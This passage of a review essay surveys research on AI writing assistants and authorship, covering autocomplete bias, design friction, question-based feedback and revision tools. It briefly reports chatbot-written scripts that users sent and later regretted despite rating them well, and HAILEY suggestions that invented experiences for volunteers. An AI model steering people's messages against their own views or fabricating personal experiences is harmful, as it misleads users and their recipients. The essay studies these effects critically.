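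A harder objection is that the writer may agree with the new view on reflection. People sometimes discover what they think by reading someone else's sentence. One participant in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* said that a suggestion "became like a kind of my idea". In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people who had already written their own paragraph preferred an AI version in 63% of cases, and in about half of those cases they preferred it because it better reflected their opinion.

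That kind of endorsement deserves respect because those people had already formed their own view and could compare it with the alternative. Someone who accepts an inline suggestion halfway through a thought has no finished view to compare it with. They may be content with the result, but that is weaker evidence of endorsement than a choice between alternatives.

In the second 2026 experiment, people kept their new view after the researchers told them about the bias, at least immediately afterwards. They may have thought it over and agreed, or attitudes may be hard to change once formed. Jakesch and colleagues later explained their own experiment to 1,469 people and gave them a link to arguments on both sides. Measuring opinions again at that point might have helped show which explanation was right, but the researchers asked for comments instead.

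### Messages about one's own life

The effects on everyday messages may well be smaller than those in the experiments. The parent knows how late the pickup was, and autocomplete is unlikely to persuade them otherwise. Many people have less firm views on standardised testing, and the 2023 experiment used social media as its topic because opinions on it were mixed. The assistants were also much more one-sided than a commercial tool would normally be. But participants used them only once, while people use email and phone keyboards for years. The 2026 experiments measured only short-term effects, so it is unknown whether the shifts last or accumulate.

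People can know the facts without having decided what to say about them. The people who introduced themselves to guests knew their own jobs and hobbies, but the assistant still affected which ones they mentioned. Similarly, the parent is sure about the 50 minutes but undecided about Friday. Suggestions seem most likely to matter for open questions like this, though nobody has yet run one of these experiments on messages to a real ex-partner or friend.

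The nearest evidence from real life comes from Sharma and colleagues, who used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Some people had asked for complete scripts to send to partners, exes or relatives, sent them, and come back upset, writing things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". About one conversation in 5,500 (0.018%) showed signs that someone had acted against their own values in this way. The true rate is probably higher, because people who regret a message have little reason to tell the chatbot.

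These people's regret shows that someone can ask for a message and choose to send it, then find that it wasn't what they wanted to say. But they had requested whole messages, so their experience isn't evidence of what suggesting a few words at the cursor would do. User ratings may not reveal the problem. In a separate set of rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation.

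## Requiring the writer to type or rewrite the text

The optional one-sentence suggestions that Zhang and colleagues tested lowered people's reported effort and sense of ownership. If ownership depends on contribution, a tool could protect it by leaving some of the work to the writer. It could offer only fragments, so that the parent complaining about the late pickup still has to write the sentences. It could also make the parent choose each word, or ask for a detailed account of what they want before drafting. Designers call this design friction, a step added to make the user contribute, wait or think.

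People count different things as their contribution to a text. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, asked 24 people to define ownership after they had written short texts with several chatbots. Seventeen said it depended on how much of the work they had done and how much the AI had. Fourteen said the ideas had to be theirs, 12 mentioned wording, structure or style, and 11 mentioned having thought the answer through. Requiring people to type every word is therefore little guarantee that the ideas are their own.

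### Suggestions nobody could use as they stand

Zhou and Sterman (2024), in *Ai.llude*, built a story editor that offers two kinds of suggestion when the writer presses Tab. One is a fluent continuation of up to 60 word fragments. The other combines four unrelated, unfinished snippets: a plot turn, a detail of the setting, a harmless background event and a jokey continuation. For the opening of *Alice in Wonderland*, the fluent version took Alice along the riverbank to a rabbit hole. The unfinished version contained a creature with a book that brings pictures to life, Alice about to give in to boredom, a squirrel in her lap and a bank of wildflowers, each ending in an ellipsis.

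A suggestion like this has to be too rough to use unchanged but good enough to be worth rewriting. Zhou and Sterman's early versions also dropped punctuation and capital letters, and pilot users found them too hard to read.

In the main study, 27 creative writers each spent about an hour on a short story. The AI menu stayed off for the first 15 minutes, or until the writer had written 150 words, so that everyone would start with their own plan.

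| Average per suggestion | Fluent | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the AI's words kept | 60% | 16% |
| Similarity in meaning between the suggestion and its final version (0 to 1) | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Insertions and deletions by the writer | 444 | 795 |

The design partly explains the difference in words kept. Someone who copies one of the four scraps exactly and deletes the rest keeps about a quarter of the words without rewriting anything. But the number of edits nearly doubled, so writers must have done more than select a scrap.

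The writers also used the two kinds of suggestion differently. Fluent continuations helped when they were stuck for a phrase. Unfinished ones seemed messier and of lower quality, but were better for comparing directions the plot might take. One writer treated the unfinished suggestions as a "launch pad" and rewrote them "completely in my own words using the ideas presented". Others read them, deleted them all and carried on with a clearer idea of what they wanted.

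Zhou and Sterman call it an open question whether the extra rewriting made the stories feel more like the writers' own. Everyone used one editor with both kinds of suggestion and then rated the whole story, so the study can't show which kind was better for ownership. The correlation between the number of edits and felt ownership was only 0.1, and with 27 people it would have to be nearly 0.4 to be statistically significant.

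A version for messages would need different scraps, based on what the writer had typed. For a parent complaining about a late pickup, it might show "50 minutes, again…", "Josie on the step…" and "before Friday, I need…". The parent would still have to write the sentences, which should help them keep their own voice. But the scraps could steer the message. "Before Friday, I need…" implies that Friday is going ahead, and a parent could finish that sentence in their own words without deciding whether it should.

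### Choosing every word

Arnold and Kim (2025), in *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing*, propose letting the writer, not the system, pick from the model's likely next words. The writer asks for a revision as usual, but gets an empty text box with a few buttons, each offering a predicted word or short phrase, like those above a phone keyboard. The writer taps one or types something else, and the buttons update to match.

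In their worked example, an imaginary Wikipedia editor, Alex, wants to make the introduction to an article about the book *Six Thinking Hats* more engaging. She types "The book" and taps to add the title and author. The buttons then offer "revolutionized", "presents" and "is", and she chooses "presents" because it doesn't exaggerate. The next options are "a revolutionary", "an innovative" and "a groundbreaking". All three are hype, which makes her realise that she doesn't know what should be engaging about the introduction. She reads the rest of the article, types "a structured", and uses the buttons for most of "approach to thinking, both individually and collectively". A chatbot would have given her a finished paragraph with the hype already in it, and she might have left it in.

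Arnold and Kim's other design highlights places in the draft where a change might help, without changing the text. Pointing at a highlighted word reveals one alternative, which may be a replacement or just a hint of another direction. When Alex points at "and", she sees "is", which prompts her to recast the sentence. She chooses "describes" rather than "is" and types the change herself.

To compare such tools with ordinary ones, Arnold and Kim suggest an "amplification ratio":

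amplification ratio = entropy of the system's output ÷ entropy of the user's input

Entropy measures unpredictability in bits. A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit, and a choice among four carries two. If each word carries five bits, a figure assumed for illustration, the 31-word calm rewrite of the pickup message carries 155. A click on "accept" or "reject" carries at most one bit, so the ratio of bits in the message to bits in the parent's choice is at least 155. If the parent had chosen each word from three buttons or typed their own, with all four options equally likely, the choices would carry 62 bits and the ratio would be 2.5.

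The ratio depends on the writer as well as the interface. If a parent always taps the first button, their choices are predictable and carry almost no information, so the ratio rises again. Arnold and Kim acknowledge that people could accept the words quickly and uncritically. So far only the two researchers and a few others have tried the designs. They found both designs useful for tightening sentences and the buttons useful for a first draft, but neither design helped with larger revisions.

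The closest test is *Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation* (Lehmann, Markert and colleagues, 2022). In the study, 18 people wrote birthday greetings and holiday texts on a phone with help from GPT-2, a fairly weak model. In one version, three phrases of 8 to 12 words appeared below the text, and tapping one added it. In the other, the AI continued the user's opening at one word per second, and the user could stop it at any point to make corrections.

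People edited more when the AI wrote live, because it often went off course, yet they felt less like the author. When they chose phrases from a list, they typed less but felt that they had written the text. So the sense of authorship doesn't simply rise with effort. Choosing the next phrase lets people decide where the message goes, whereas correcting text as the AI writes it is mostly repairing decisions the AI has already made. A better model would need fewer repairs, which would leave the user with even less to do.

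### Longer prompts

When people write with a chatbot, their main contribution is the prompt. Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, tested how much the prompt's length affects writers' sense of ownership. Thirty-one people each produced four stories of 150 to 200 words, each about three given nouns. They wrote one story themselves and had GPT-3.5 write the other three from prompts of different lengths. Joshi and Vogel measured ownership by averaging the answers to four questions, a measure that Zhang and colleagues later adopted.

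| What the participant wrote | Felt ownership (1 to 7) | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|
| A 3-word prompt | 1.80 | 5.3 |
| A prompt of 50 to 100 words | 3.90 | 3.9 |
| A prompt of 150 to 200 words | 4.57 | 8.4 |
| The story itself | 6.29 | 9.5 |

(The time for three-word prompts varied enormously, so a few very slow sessions probably explain that average.)

A medium-length prompt seems to offer the best trade-off between ownership and time. It closed 47% of the gap in ownership between a three-word prompt and writing alone, and took 41% as long as writing alone. The longest prompts closed 62% of the gap, but they took 88% as long and were about as mentally demanding as writing the story. In a second experiment, with 34 other people and prompts of up to 250 words, ownership stayed at about 4.6, well below the 6.2 for unaided stories.

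The longer prompts worked partly because people filled them with plot, much of which reappeared in the result. One participant noticed that ChatGPT then produced "a story that is almost the same as mine". A prompt as long as the pickup text would already be a draft of it, and a parent who has written one may need only a spelling check.

Few people write long prompts without a reason, so Joshi and Vogel also designed a submit button that users have to hold down if their prompt is short:

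holding time = maximum wait × (1 − words in the prompt ÷ 150)

With a maximum wait of 20 seconds, a user must hold the button for 18 seconds to submit a 15-word prompt, but can submit one of 150 words or more with a normal click. Among 156 people, prompts averaged 35 words with an ordinary button and 77 with the 20-second version. Raising the maximum to 60 seconds made no further difference. Most people wrote either fewer than 50 words or more than 150. Some who kept their prompts short thought the wait was well worth it, and one said that holding the button took "far less time and effort" than writing.

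That experiment didn't measure ownership, but a follow-up did. In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, Joshi and Vogel (2026) gave 29 people an ordinary button, then the holding button and a slider in random order. To submit a very short prompt with the slider, users had to move it up and down more than 200 times. With the ordinary button, the median prompt was 15 words long and median ownership was 28 on a scale of 0 to 100. These rose to 35 words and 41 with the holding button, and to 49 words and 48 with the slider. Frustration also rose. Everyone used the ordinary button first, so some of the gain may have come from people becoming more engaged with the task.

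Some of the sense of ownership may also have come from the effort. One participant reported "a slightly deeper connection" to the story after moving the slider, "since I sort of had to work for it". But moving a slider contributes nothing to a story. If it makes people feel more like authors, the ownership score measures something besides authorship, and a company could raise it by making its product take more effort to use.

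In a second experiment, 30 other people also saw questions from an AI whenever they stopped typing, such as how the relationship between the characters influenced the story. The median prompt now exceeded 150 words with the holding button or the slider, but people's sense of ownership was not reliably higher than in the group that saw no questions. Ownership may have reached the same plateau as before, or details that people add in answer to an AI's question may feel less like their own. The groups were also so small that a moderate gain could have gone undetected. Across both experiments, the best predictor of ownership was how mentally demanding people found the task, ahead of how much they wrote.

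### Six kinds of friction compared

Chen and Gero reviewed 73 earlier designs that deliberately slow people down and found three main methods: asking the user to contribute more, restricting access to the output, and changing what the system produces. They then built two chatbots for each method.

- Long prompts: the user must write at least 20 words, and the reply is at most about half as long as the prompt.
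- Own answer first: the user drafts a tentative answer, and the AI comments on it and builds on it.
- Four keys: the reply is blurred unless the user holds down 1, 2, 9 and 0 together, which takes both hands.
- Timer: the user moves a slider to see the reply for 15 seconds, and can't copy it.
- One sentence: the AI gives a single sentence per turn.
- Questions only: the AI replies with questions that challenge the user's thinking and never supplies an answer.

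Each of the 24 participants used all six, plus an ordinary chatbot and a version with no AI. Each time, they wrote 50 to 80 words on an assigned topic, such as whether nuclear power should meet future energy needs. They then did 50 sums to clear their short-term memory and wrote down what they could recall of each text. With the ordinary chatbot, people took 3.15 minutes on average, rated their ownership of the text at 2.00 out of 5 and scored 0.38 out of 1 for recall.

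| Difference from the ordinary chatbot | Ownership | Minutes | Workload | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing alone | +2.71 | +1.33 | +3.44 | +0.50 |
| Questions only | +2.25 | +2.96 | +5.59 | +0.40 |
| Long prompts | +1.92 | +3.41 | +5.73 | +0.23 |
| One sentence at a time | +1.38 | about +2 | +4.56 | +0.21 |

The other three raised ownership by 1.00 to 1.21 points. All six led to higher ownership than the ordinary chatbot, which supports the idea that ownership rises with how much people contribute. The two that left people the most to write came closest to the level of ownership people had when writing alone.

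But writing alone did better than every row below it on every measure in the table. Writing with any of the six frictions took longer, on average, than writing without AI, and all but "own answer first" were also more work. With long prompts, people spent about six and a half minutes on a paragraph that took them four and a half unaided. No readers judged the texts, so the frictions may have improved the writing, though participants didn't rate their own performance reliably higher with any of them. On this evidence, someone who can write the message unaided is probably better off doing so. Friction makes more sense for people who would otherwise paste in the chatbot's answer, or who need something from the AI that they can't supply, such as facts or fluency in a second language.

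A length rule can only count words, so people who want the old chatbot back can pad their prompts. The long-prompt chatbot rejected the crudest repetition, but one participant got past the minimum by adding strings of single letters to ordinary requests, and another pasted the AI's earlier replies into new prompts. A third complained of having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words".

When the chatbot wrote only one sentence per turn, people sent about six prompts for each text, compared with two for the ordinary chatbot. One participant asked in turn for a thesis, a claim, an explanation, evidence and examples, and so had to plan the argument. Of the frictions tested, only this one and the questions-only version made people reliably better at picking out their own sentence from three imitations.

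"Own answer first" had the most surprising result. It took the least work of the six frictions, and when Chen and Gero asked in interviews which one had given people the greatest sense of ownership, it was the second most common answer. Yet its ratings straight after writing were among the lowest of the six, and recall was not reliably better than with the ordinary chatbot. This is probably because the AI could still give people nearly complete prose once they had stated their position, so they recognised the idea as theirs but hadn't done much with the words. That might suit a parent who cares about making the right decision on Friday and not at all about style.

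### When the effort reaches the message

Extra effort contributes to a message when it adds something to it, such as a fact, a decision or a sentence. Effort that would have been just as useful for any other message goes into fighting the interface. Answering a question about nuclear power produces part of an argument, while holding down four keys or typing a row of single letters produces nothing. People using the timer and the four keys said the need to get the text back distracted them. One participant was preoccupied with "this sudden loss of info" and another couldn't scroll. One said of the timer, "I just wrote it myself." These designs did raise ownership, but they may have done so by putting people off the AI altogether.

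The same step can help or get in the way, depending on what the writer has already decided. One participant in Chen and Gero's study liked the questions because they suggested directions to think in. Another had already chosen a position and wanted "information or things to back up my thoughts", so more questions only got in the way. Similarly, having to write that sentence unaided could help a parent who hasn't decided about Friday, but a parent who has already decided and wants to check the spelling would be doing the same work twice.

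For this reason, many participants wanted to turn friction on and off, or to move between questions and direct help. Optional friction would spare people pointless effort, but those who most need to slow down may be the least likely to turn it on. If friction is compulsory, anyone who dislikes it can open another app. Chen and Gero see ChatGPT's Study Mode as a sign of some demand for optional friction. OpenAI introduced the mode in 2025 to take users through problems step by step instead of just answering.

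Apart from Lehmann and colleagues' birthday greetings, these experiments used stories and short essays on assigned subjects, and participants had no personal reason to care about the result. People writing real messages might be more or less willing to make the extra effort. Someone writing to a girlfriend's grandmother on her 80th birthday may be glad to spend three more minutes finding the words. The parent with a crying child indoors has less patience and is more likely to hold down the button, type nonsense to reach the minimum, or send the angry draft as it is.

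## Giving questions and feedback instead of wording

Making a tool awkward to use is one way to keep people writing. Another is to give them comments and no text. After the parent types the message about the late pickup, such a tool might respond in any of these ways, all invented:

- "Your main point seems to be that the other parent is selfish."
- "Are you cancelling Friday, or do you want a promise about it?"
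- "Say what you want the other parent to do next time."

The first is a summary, the second a question and the third advice. None of them can be pasted into the message, so the parent has to decide what to do about Friday and then write the message, two steps that the calm rewrite let them skip.

Giving comments instead of text protects a writer's wording far better than their judgement, because comments can steer a message just as unfinished snippets can. A parent who answers "What would make Friday go smoothly?" may drop a threat from their draft without considering whether to keep it. Even an alert, such as a tone warning or a notice that an online debate is getting tense, implies that something needs softening.

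### A sidebar that describes the draft

*Towards Full Authorship with AI* (Kim, Flanagan and colleagues, 2024) describes Textfocals, an add-in for Microsoft Word that shows comments on cards beside the draft. The language model, GPT-3.5, reads the paragraph that contains the cursor but can't edit it. To produce one kind of summary, the model lists ten concepts from the paragraph, scores them for relevance and shows the top three in two or three words each. Another kind gives the paragraph's main claim as briefly as possible. Other buttons produce questions the writer seems to be answering, questions a reader might have, or a list of advice. Users can edit the instructions behind each button.

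A summary of a paragraph can reveal a gap between what the writer meant and what they wrote, even to someone who has just written it. Four university staff and professors tried Textfocals on their own drafts, including a newsletter and a grant proposal. One saw "tagging the creator" on a card, realised that the draft had mentioned it only in passing, and said, "Maybe that's an idea that I could develop a little bit more." They also used the summaries to work out how readers might misunderstand the text. A parent who meant to write about Josie might be equally surprised to learn that the message is mainly about selfishness. The model's reading is only a guess, though, at how the other parent will take the message.

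The advice was harder to use. One card recommended reorganising a paragraph to flow "logically", and the writer wondered what that meant. Another writer, told to use shorter sentences, said, "I want the program to show me what it suggests I do." A third kept pasting the advice into a separate chatbot to get an example. Kim and colleagues conclude that such advice should come with examples, which would reintroduce the AI's wording.

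Some of the questions were useless because the next paragraph already answered them. That is easy to fix, since current models can process a whole document. It is harder to fix for messages because much of their context lies outside the text. Without the earlier messages, a tool would have no record of how often the other parent had been late, and it might generate a question about who Josie is.

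The researchers also had the four people use a chatbot, but they ran the sessions too inconsistently to compare the two tools. The sessions show how writers use such comments, but not whether the comments improve their writing.

### Questions or completions for a thank-you letter

Chen and Gero tested their questions-only chatbot on short texts about assigned topics. In *Supporting Without Taking Over*, Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026) compared questions with inline completions for more personal writing. They randomly assigned 401 people to write either a letter thanking a particular person or a private reflection on what they were grateful for. Everyone wrote for at least 15 minutes with Ami, an assistant that ran on GPT-4o.

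Ami showed half the participants a question when they requested one or stopped typing for 20 seconds, such as "How has your friendship influenced or enhanced your experience with your hobby?" For the other half, it suggested a way to continue their sentence after a pause of about one second. After someone typed "Dear Baba, I just wanted to start off by saying", it suggested "thank you for always being there for me." The researchers instructed the model to keep completions to 5 to 15 words, copy the writer's tone and avoid words such as "truly" and "deeply".

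| Measure | Which help scored higher? | Correlation with accepting more completions |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership, on a slider between "me" and "AI" | Questions | −0.43 |
| Ownership, on a rating scale | No reliable difference | −0.24 |
| Control, on a slider | No reliable difference | −0.24 |
| Control, on a rating scale | No reliable difference | −0.29 |
| Who took the lead, on a slider | No reliable difference | −0.35 |
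| User experience | Completions | +0.22 |
| Usability | Completions | +0.12, not reliable |
| Gain in positive over negative feelings | Completions | +0.05, not reliable |

The ownership slider was the one Draxler and colleagues used for their postcards, but with a range of −100 to +100. Among people writing reflections, those who got questions placed the text about 22 points closer to "me", or 11% of the slider's length. Among people writing letters, the difference was not statistically reliable. The gaps for reflections and letters didn't reliably differ from each other, so these results don't show that questions protect ownership only in private writing. But the evidence is weakest for letters, the kind of writing most like a message.

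The slider and the rating scale probably gave different results because they measure different things. Letter writers accepted only about one completion in eight, so they could fully agree with rating-scale statements such as "I drafted this text" and still feel that the AI deserved a small share of the credit. People who got questions had no AI wording in their text to credit.

Completions were more pleasant to use than questions. People writing reflections rated them about seven points higher on a 100-point usability scale. Across both kinds of writing, people's balance of positive over negative feelings improved by 0.8 to 1.6 points with completions, and stayed level or fell by up to half a point with questions. These changes are small, since the scale spans 48 points.

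The participants' comments help explain these scores. Twelve per cent of those who got questions said the help made them think more deeply, compared with 2% of those who got completions. But 15% of the questions group hardly used the questions or felt no need for them, and 16% reported that Ami was offline, showed errors or never appeared, as did 11% of the completions group. One participant said that reading a question made them pause, which brought up another question, until "it would snowball". Completions interrupted people's thoughts more often than questions did, and sometimes covered the text. One person said, "If something is rejected, it shouldn't reappear", which is some evidence that writers would value a tool that remembers refusals.

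The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of withholding words. The completions appeared much sooner than the questions, and people who got completions could also press a button for advice, such as to include specific memories. No participants wrote without AI, so the questions may also have lowered people's sense of ownership. The researchers also told participants that their writing would stay confidential, so they didn't have to imagine the recipient reading the letter.

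Bui and colleagues found no sign that either kind of help made people more or less open about themselves. A language model rated how deeply each text disclosed feelings, thoughts and personal information, from 1 to 3. Letters disclosed feelings more deeply, and reflections disclosed thoughts more deeply, whichever kind of help people had. But the average for personal information was already 2.92, which left almost no room for a tool to raise it.

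### Why heavy users felt less ownership

The last column of the table covers only people who got completions. Bui and colleagues calculated each person's acceptance rate as

accepted completions ÷ (accepted completions + completions dismissed or typed past)

They then ranked people by this rate and by each of their answers. A correlation of −1 would mean that people who accepted more always felt less ownership, without exception. The correlation for the ownership slider was −0.43, which is moderate. Squaring it gives about 0.18, so the acceptance and slider rankings share roughly 18% of their variance.

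The researchers randomly assigned people to a tool, but people chose how much of its text to take, so something other than accepting completions may explain why they felt less like the author. Accepting completions could plausibly have this effect, since each one puts more AI wording in the text. But someone who had picked a recipient they didn't feel strongly about might have accepted more suggestions because they had little to say, and felt detached from the letter for the same reason. A person who finds writing difficult might also rely on the tool more and hesitate to call any text their own, however they produced it.

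People rated their ownership after writing, but they could have felt detached from the start, so the order doesn't show that accepting suggestions lowered ownership. To test that, researchers could randomly vary how often completions appear, or how well they fit the draft, and see whether ownership falls in the group that ends up accepting more. Kadoma and colleagues came close to this by comparing self-assured and hesitant suggestions, but the style itself may have affected ownership.

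People who gave a thumbs-up to more of Ami's questions did not feel less ownership. This is only weak evidence in favour of questions, because a thumbs-up shows that someone found a question helpful, not whether they used it, and only 110 of the 199 people who got questions rated any.

### Hints for an argument with strangers

People also sometimes don't know what to say. Li, Bae and colleagues (2026) studied counterspeech, or replies by ordinary users that challenge objectionable or misleading posts, in *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration*. They asked 550 people to answer two posts sceptical of COVID-19 vaccines, one based on statistics and one on a personal story.

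The participants wrote in one of four ways. Some wrote alone. Others had a guided tool with buttons labelled "Give me a hint", "Make it substantial", "Make it vivid" and "Make it clear". A third group could ask a chatbot for anything while writing, which the researchers call unguided co-writing. The rest wrote a draft, then revised it with AI help. Everyone rated their own replies from 1 to 7.

| How people wrote | Effective | True to own tone | True to own thoughts |
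|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 5.69 | 6.28 | 6.35 |
| With the guided tool | 6.07 | 5.77 | 6.24 |
| With the unguided chatbot | 5.98 | 5.83 | 5.91 |
| Alone first, then with AI revision | 6.16 | 5.74 | 6.18 |

Compared with people who wrote alone, all three groups with AI rated their replies as more effective but less true to their own tone. Only the group with the unguided chatbot also rated their replies as less true to their own thoughts. This drop was clear for replies to the statistical post (0.67 points) but not for replies to the personal story. Perhaps people can usually answer a story on their own, but need the chatbot to supply the argument when they have to explain what is wrong with a statistic.

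That result is encouraging for tools that structure the help, but it doesn't show that guidance is better, because the guided group's score for own thoughts didn't differ reliably from the unguided group's. The guided tool also wasn't limited to feedback, since three of its buttons improved or expanded the user's text. The main analysis left out 31 people who had AI available but never used it, which makes the groups slightly less comparable.

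People in the guided group often wanted help with content. They asked for a hint before writing anything in 51% of their sessions (59% for the statistical post and 41% for the story). In 86% of sessions, they used either the hint button or the one that made a draft more substantial.

Li and colleagues suggest that AI could draw more people into such arguments, because participants who thought their replies were effective were more willing to post them. But the groups with AI were no more willing to post than the group without it. Only the writers judged their replies, so the replies may not have been more persuasive either.

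### Asking what to do and then writing it oneself

Some people talk through a situation with a chatbot, as they might with a friend, and then write the message themselves. Wan and Hwang (2026), in *From Content to Strategy*, interviewed 26 people who did this, aged 19 to 30 and mostly Chinese. Participants typically began by asking the AI to analyse what had happened and what the other person might be thinking, then asked for a strategy or rehearsed the conversation.

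They were happy to have AI write polite, error-free messages to a boss or tutor. With partners, friends and family, they preferred to take the AI's idea and put it in their own words, because AI wording sounded artificial. One said of the AI's contribution, "I could have said those words myself", and valued it for a perspective he hadn't considered.

Many also said the analysis calmed them before they wrote. One woman had lost all her money to a scam, and her parents' reaction felt like blame. The AI suggested that they were probably worried about her. She later explained her feelings to them, and the tension eased. That kind of help could change the pickup message more than editing its tone would, since a parent who comes to believe the traffic story may no longer want to call anyone selfish.

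But the AI gets only the user's side. It couldn't know what the woman's parents felt, and the charitable explanation could have been wrong. Participants agreed that it tended to recommend avoiding or calming conflict, and a few thought this could hide deeper problems. So people can write every word themselves and still take the same softer position that a rewriting tool would have given them. But having to put that position into words gives them another chance to notice if they don't mean it.

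Wan and Hwang also asked how participants would feel if someone used AI to communicate with them. Most saw it as a sign of care. One was close to tears when she learned that her mother had asked an AI how to talk to her. A few disagreed, although they had all used AI this way themselves. One called it "taking a shortcut in the process of building a relationship with me", and another called it "a perfunctory act".

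Both reactions make sense, because people can consult a chatbot to make an effort or to avoid one. The mother was trying to understand her daughter, whereas someone who asks for the quickest way to end an argument is using AI to avoid that work. The recipient seldom knows which happened. Wan and Hwang interviewed only people who used AI for advice, who have an obvious reason to view the practice favorably, so opinion among recipients in general could be quite different.

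Some evidence suggests that taking advice affects what people put in a message. In *AI-mediated social support*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues compared supportive messages that people wrote with AI guidance to messages written entirely by AI. The guided messages were more likely to include something about the writer in return, and readers rated them as more authentic, partly for that reason. If a model writes "I've been there too", only the sender knows whether it's true and what happened.

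### When the words are missing

"I don't know what to say" can mean several things. The parent may not have decided what to do about Friday. A question helps then, because nobody else can make that decision. Someone writing to a girlfriend's grandmother may feel plenty of affection but not know where to start. Asking what she remembers about the grandmother could bring up a detail that a model would not have. Participants in the gratitude experiment described this kind of help, and one called the questions "a little bump to get going".

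Questions help much less when people know what they mean but can't phrase it. Suppose a father writing in his second language wants to say that he is angry about the pickup but isn't ending the arrangement. If he is asked what he wants for Friday, he has to answer with another sentence he can't write. Advice to "sound firm but fair" won't help either unless he already knows how to do that in English. Bui and colleagues accepted only people fluent in English, so their results leave out many of the writers who most need suggested wording.

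Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *PeerPen*, studied volunteers in online mental health communities. These volunteers often want to help but struggle to phrase a reply, or worry that they will do harm, and many end up not replying. The researchers built a tool that could draft a reply or suggest changes to the volunteer's own, and interviewed 15 people who tried it on real posts. The tool made replying easier and gave them more confidence.

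The participants judged ownership by whether the intention was theirs and whether they decided how to express it, as well as by how much text the AI had supplied. By that standard, a volunteer who knows what comfort they want to offer can borrow a sentence and still regard the reply as their own. These were interviews about a prototype, with no comparison group, but they suggest that avoiding AI wording isn't the only way to protect authorship.

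A tool could therefore begin with a question. After the father answers, in any language or in broken phrases, it could offer one sentence with the same meaning for him to check against what he meant. But if he can't write "I'm angry, but Friday still stands" in English, he may also be unable to tell whether the suggested sentence is too harsh or too mild, and more questions from the tool won't help him judge its tone. He may need a translation back into his own language, or a friend who speaks both languages.

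## Revision tools in tense and emotional conversations

Fluent writers who are upset can have the same trouble as a father who can't tell whether an English sentence is too harsh. They know what the words mean but misjudge how the other person will take them. A revision tool can offer a second opinion, but angry people rarely ask for one, so designers might have the tool step in unasked in the conversations where wording matters most. The tool can do this without imposing a rewrite if it pauses a message before it is sent and still lets the writer send it unchanged.

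### Rephrasing an argument about guns

Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, tested an interruption of this kind in live online arguments about gun control. In October 2022, they recruited 1,574 Americans and paired people who wanted stricter gun laws with people who didn't. In some pairs, one person had an assistant that ran on GPT-3.

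At every other turn, the assistant held back that person's message and showed three alternatives. One restated the partner's point, another acknowledged the partner's view as legitimate without agreeing with it, and the third was simply more polite. The person could send or edit any of these, or send the original. The alternatives appeared whatever the tone of the message.

People accepted about two-thirds of the rephrasings. (The paper counts 1,798 accepted rephrasings but only 899 replaced messages, exactly half as many, so it may have counted each one twice. If it doubled both totals, the two-thirds still holds.)

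| Compared with chats without AI | The partner | The person with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood and respected | Up about 4 percentage points | No reliable gain |
| Willingness to respect opponents' views in general | Up about 2.5 points, or 6 after four prompts | Up by a similar amount |
| Change in views on gun laws | No difference | No difference |

The benefits were modest, and when the researchers contacted people again nearly three months later, they found no sign that the effects had lasted. Only 44% of participants stayed for a full-length chat, so the figure for four prompts comes from the more persistent participants.

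The partner probably gained more because all three kinds of rephrasing were meant to make the partner feel heard. Opinions didn't change, whereas in the autocomplete experiments people's views moved towards the assistant's. Here people had written their own message before they saw an alternative, and the assistant was supposed to keep their position.

It is less certain that the tool preserved people's positions. Argyle and colleagues checked that the accepted versions covered the same topics as the originals, such as background checks or school safety. But "Nobody needs a rifle like that" and "I sometimes wonder whether people need rifles like that" cover the same topic with different degrees of certainty. The accepted versions also contained more hedges, as we would expect if some people ended up sounding less sure than they were.

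### Suggestions that wait for a click

HAILEY, a tool for volunteers who answer strangers' posts about their mental health, interrupts less. It offers help in a line above the text box and makes suggestions only if the volunteer clicks. It proposes specific changes, such as replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!" or inserting a question at the end. The volunteer can apply a change with a "Replace" or "Insert" button and edit the result. They can also reload for other suggestions, put an idea into their own words, or ignore the advice.

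In *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial with 300 users of TalkLife, a peer-support platform. All participants had brief training in empathy and then answered ten real posts, 139 of them with the AI tool HAILEY and 161 without. Other TalkLife users compared the replies and rated those written with HAILEY as more empathic 47% of the time, and the unaided replies as more empathic 37% of the time. On an automatic measure of empathy, the average score was 19.6% higher with HAILEY, but this was a small difference on a scale from 0 to 6 (1.77 compared with 1.48).

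The gain on that measure was 38.9% among people who said afterwards that they had found the replies hard to write. This fits the idea that such tools help people who struggle the most, but using HAILEY may also have changed who found the task hard, which could bias the comparison.

Few people relied on HAILEY for everything. Of the 116 whose habits the researchers could classify, 16% consulted it for every post, 56% often, 6% once and 22% never. Only three people consulted it and used its suggestions every time. These results are reassuring for a session of about 20 minutes, but they can't show what happens over months.

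Nearly 70% of the people given HAILEY said they felt more confident about giving support afterwards. Some described learning from it, including one who noticed a habit of offering advice before showing empathy. But they had also just received training and practised on ten posts, which could have raised their confidence without any AI.

Nobody sent these replies to the people who wrote the posts, so the trial measured how empathic the replies seemed to others, not whether anyone felt comforted. Some suggestions also included made-up experiences for the volunteer. One participant complained that they would "consistently assume I've been through the same thing".

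Newer research has added less than one might expect. A 2026 review by Vannoy and colleagues describes a randomised trial of just-in-time empathy suggestions but, judging by the description, this is almost certainly HAILEY. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a 2026 study of invented end-of-life cases in intensive care, found that explanations doctors had revised from AI drafts got the highest ratings, especially for empathy. The study couldn't separate the AI's contribution from the benefit of drafting and then revising. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, a 2025 meta-analysis, proposes the opposite order, with the clinician writing the reply and AI adjusting its tone, and calls for randomised trials to test this.

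### A warning with no wording

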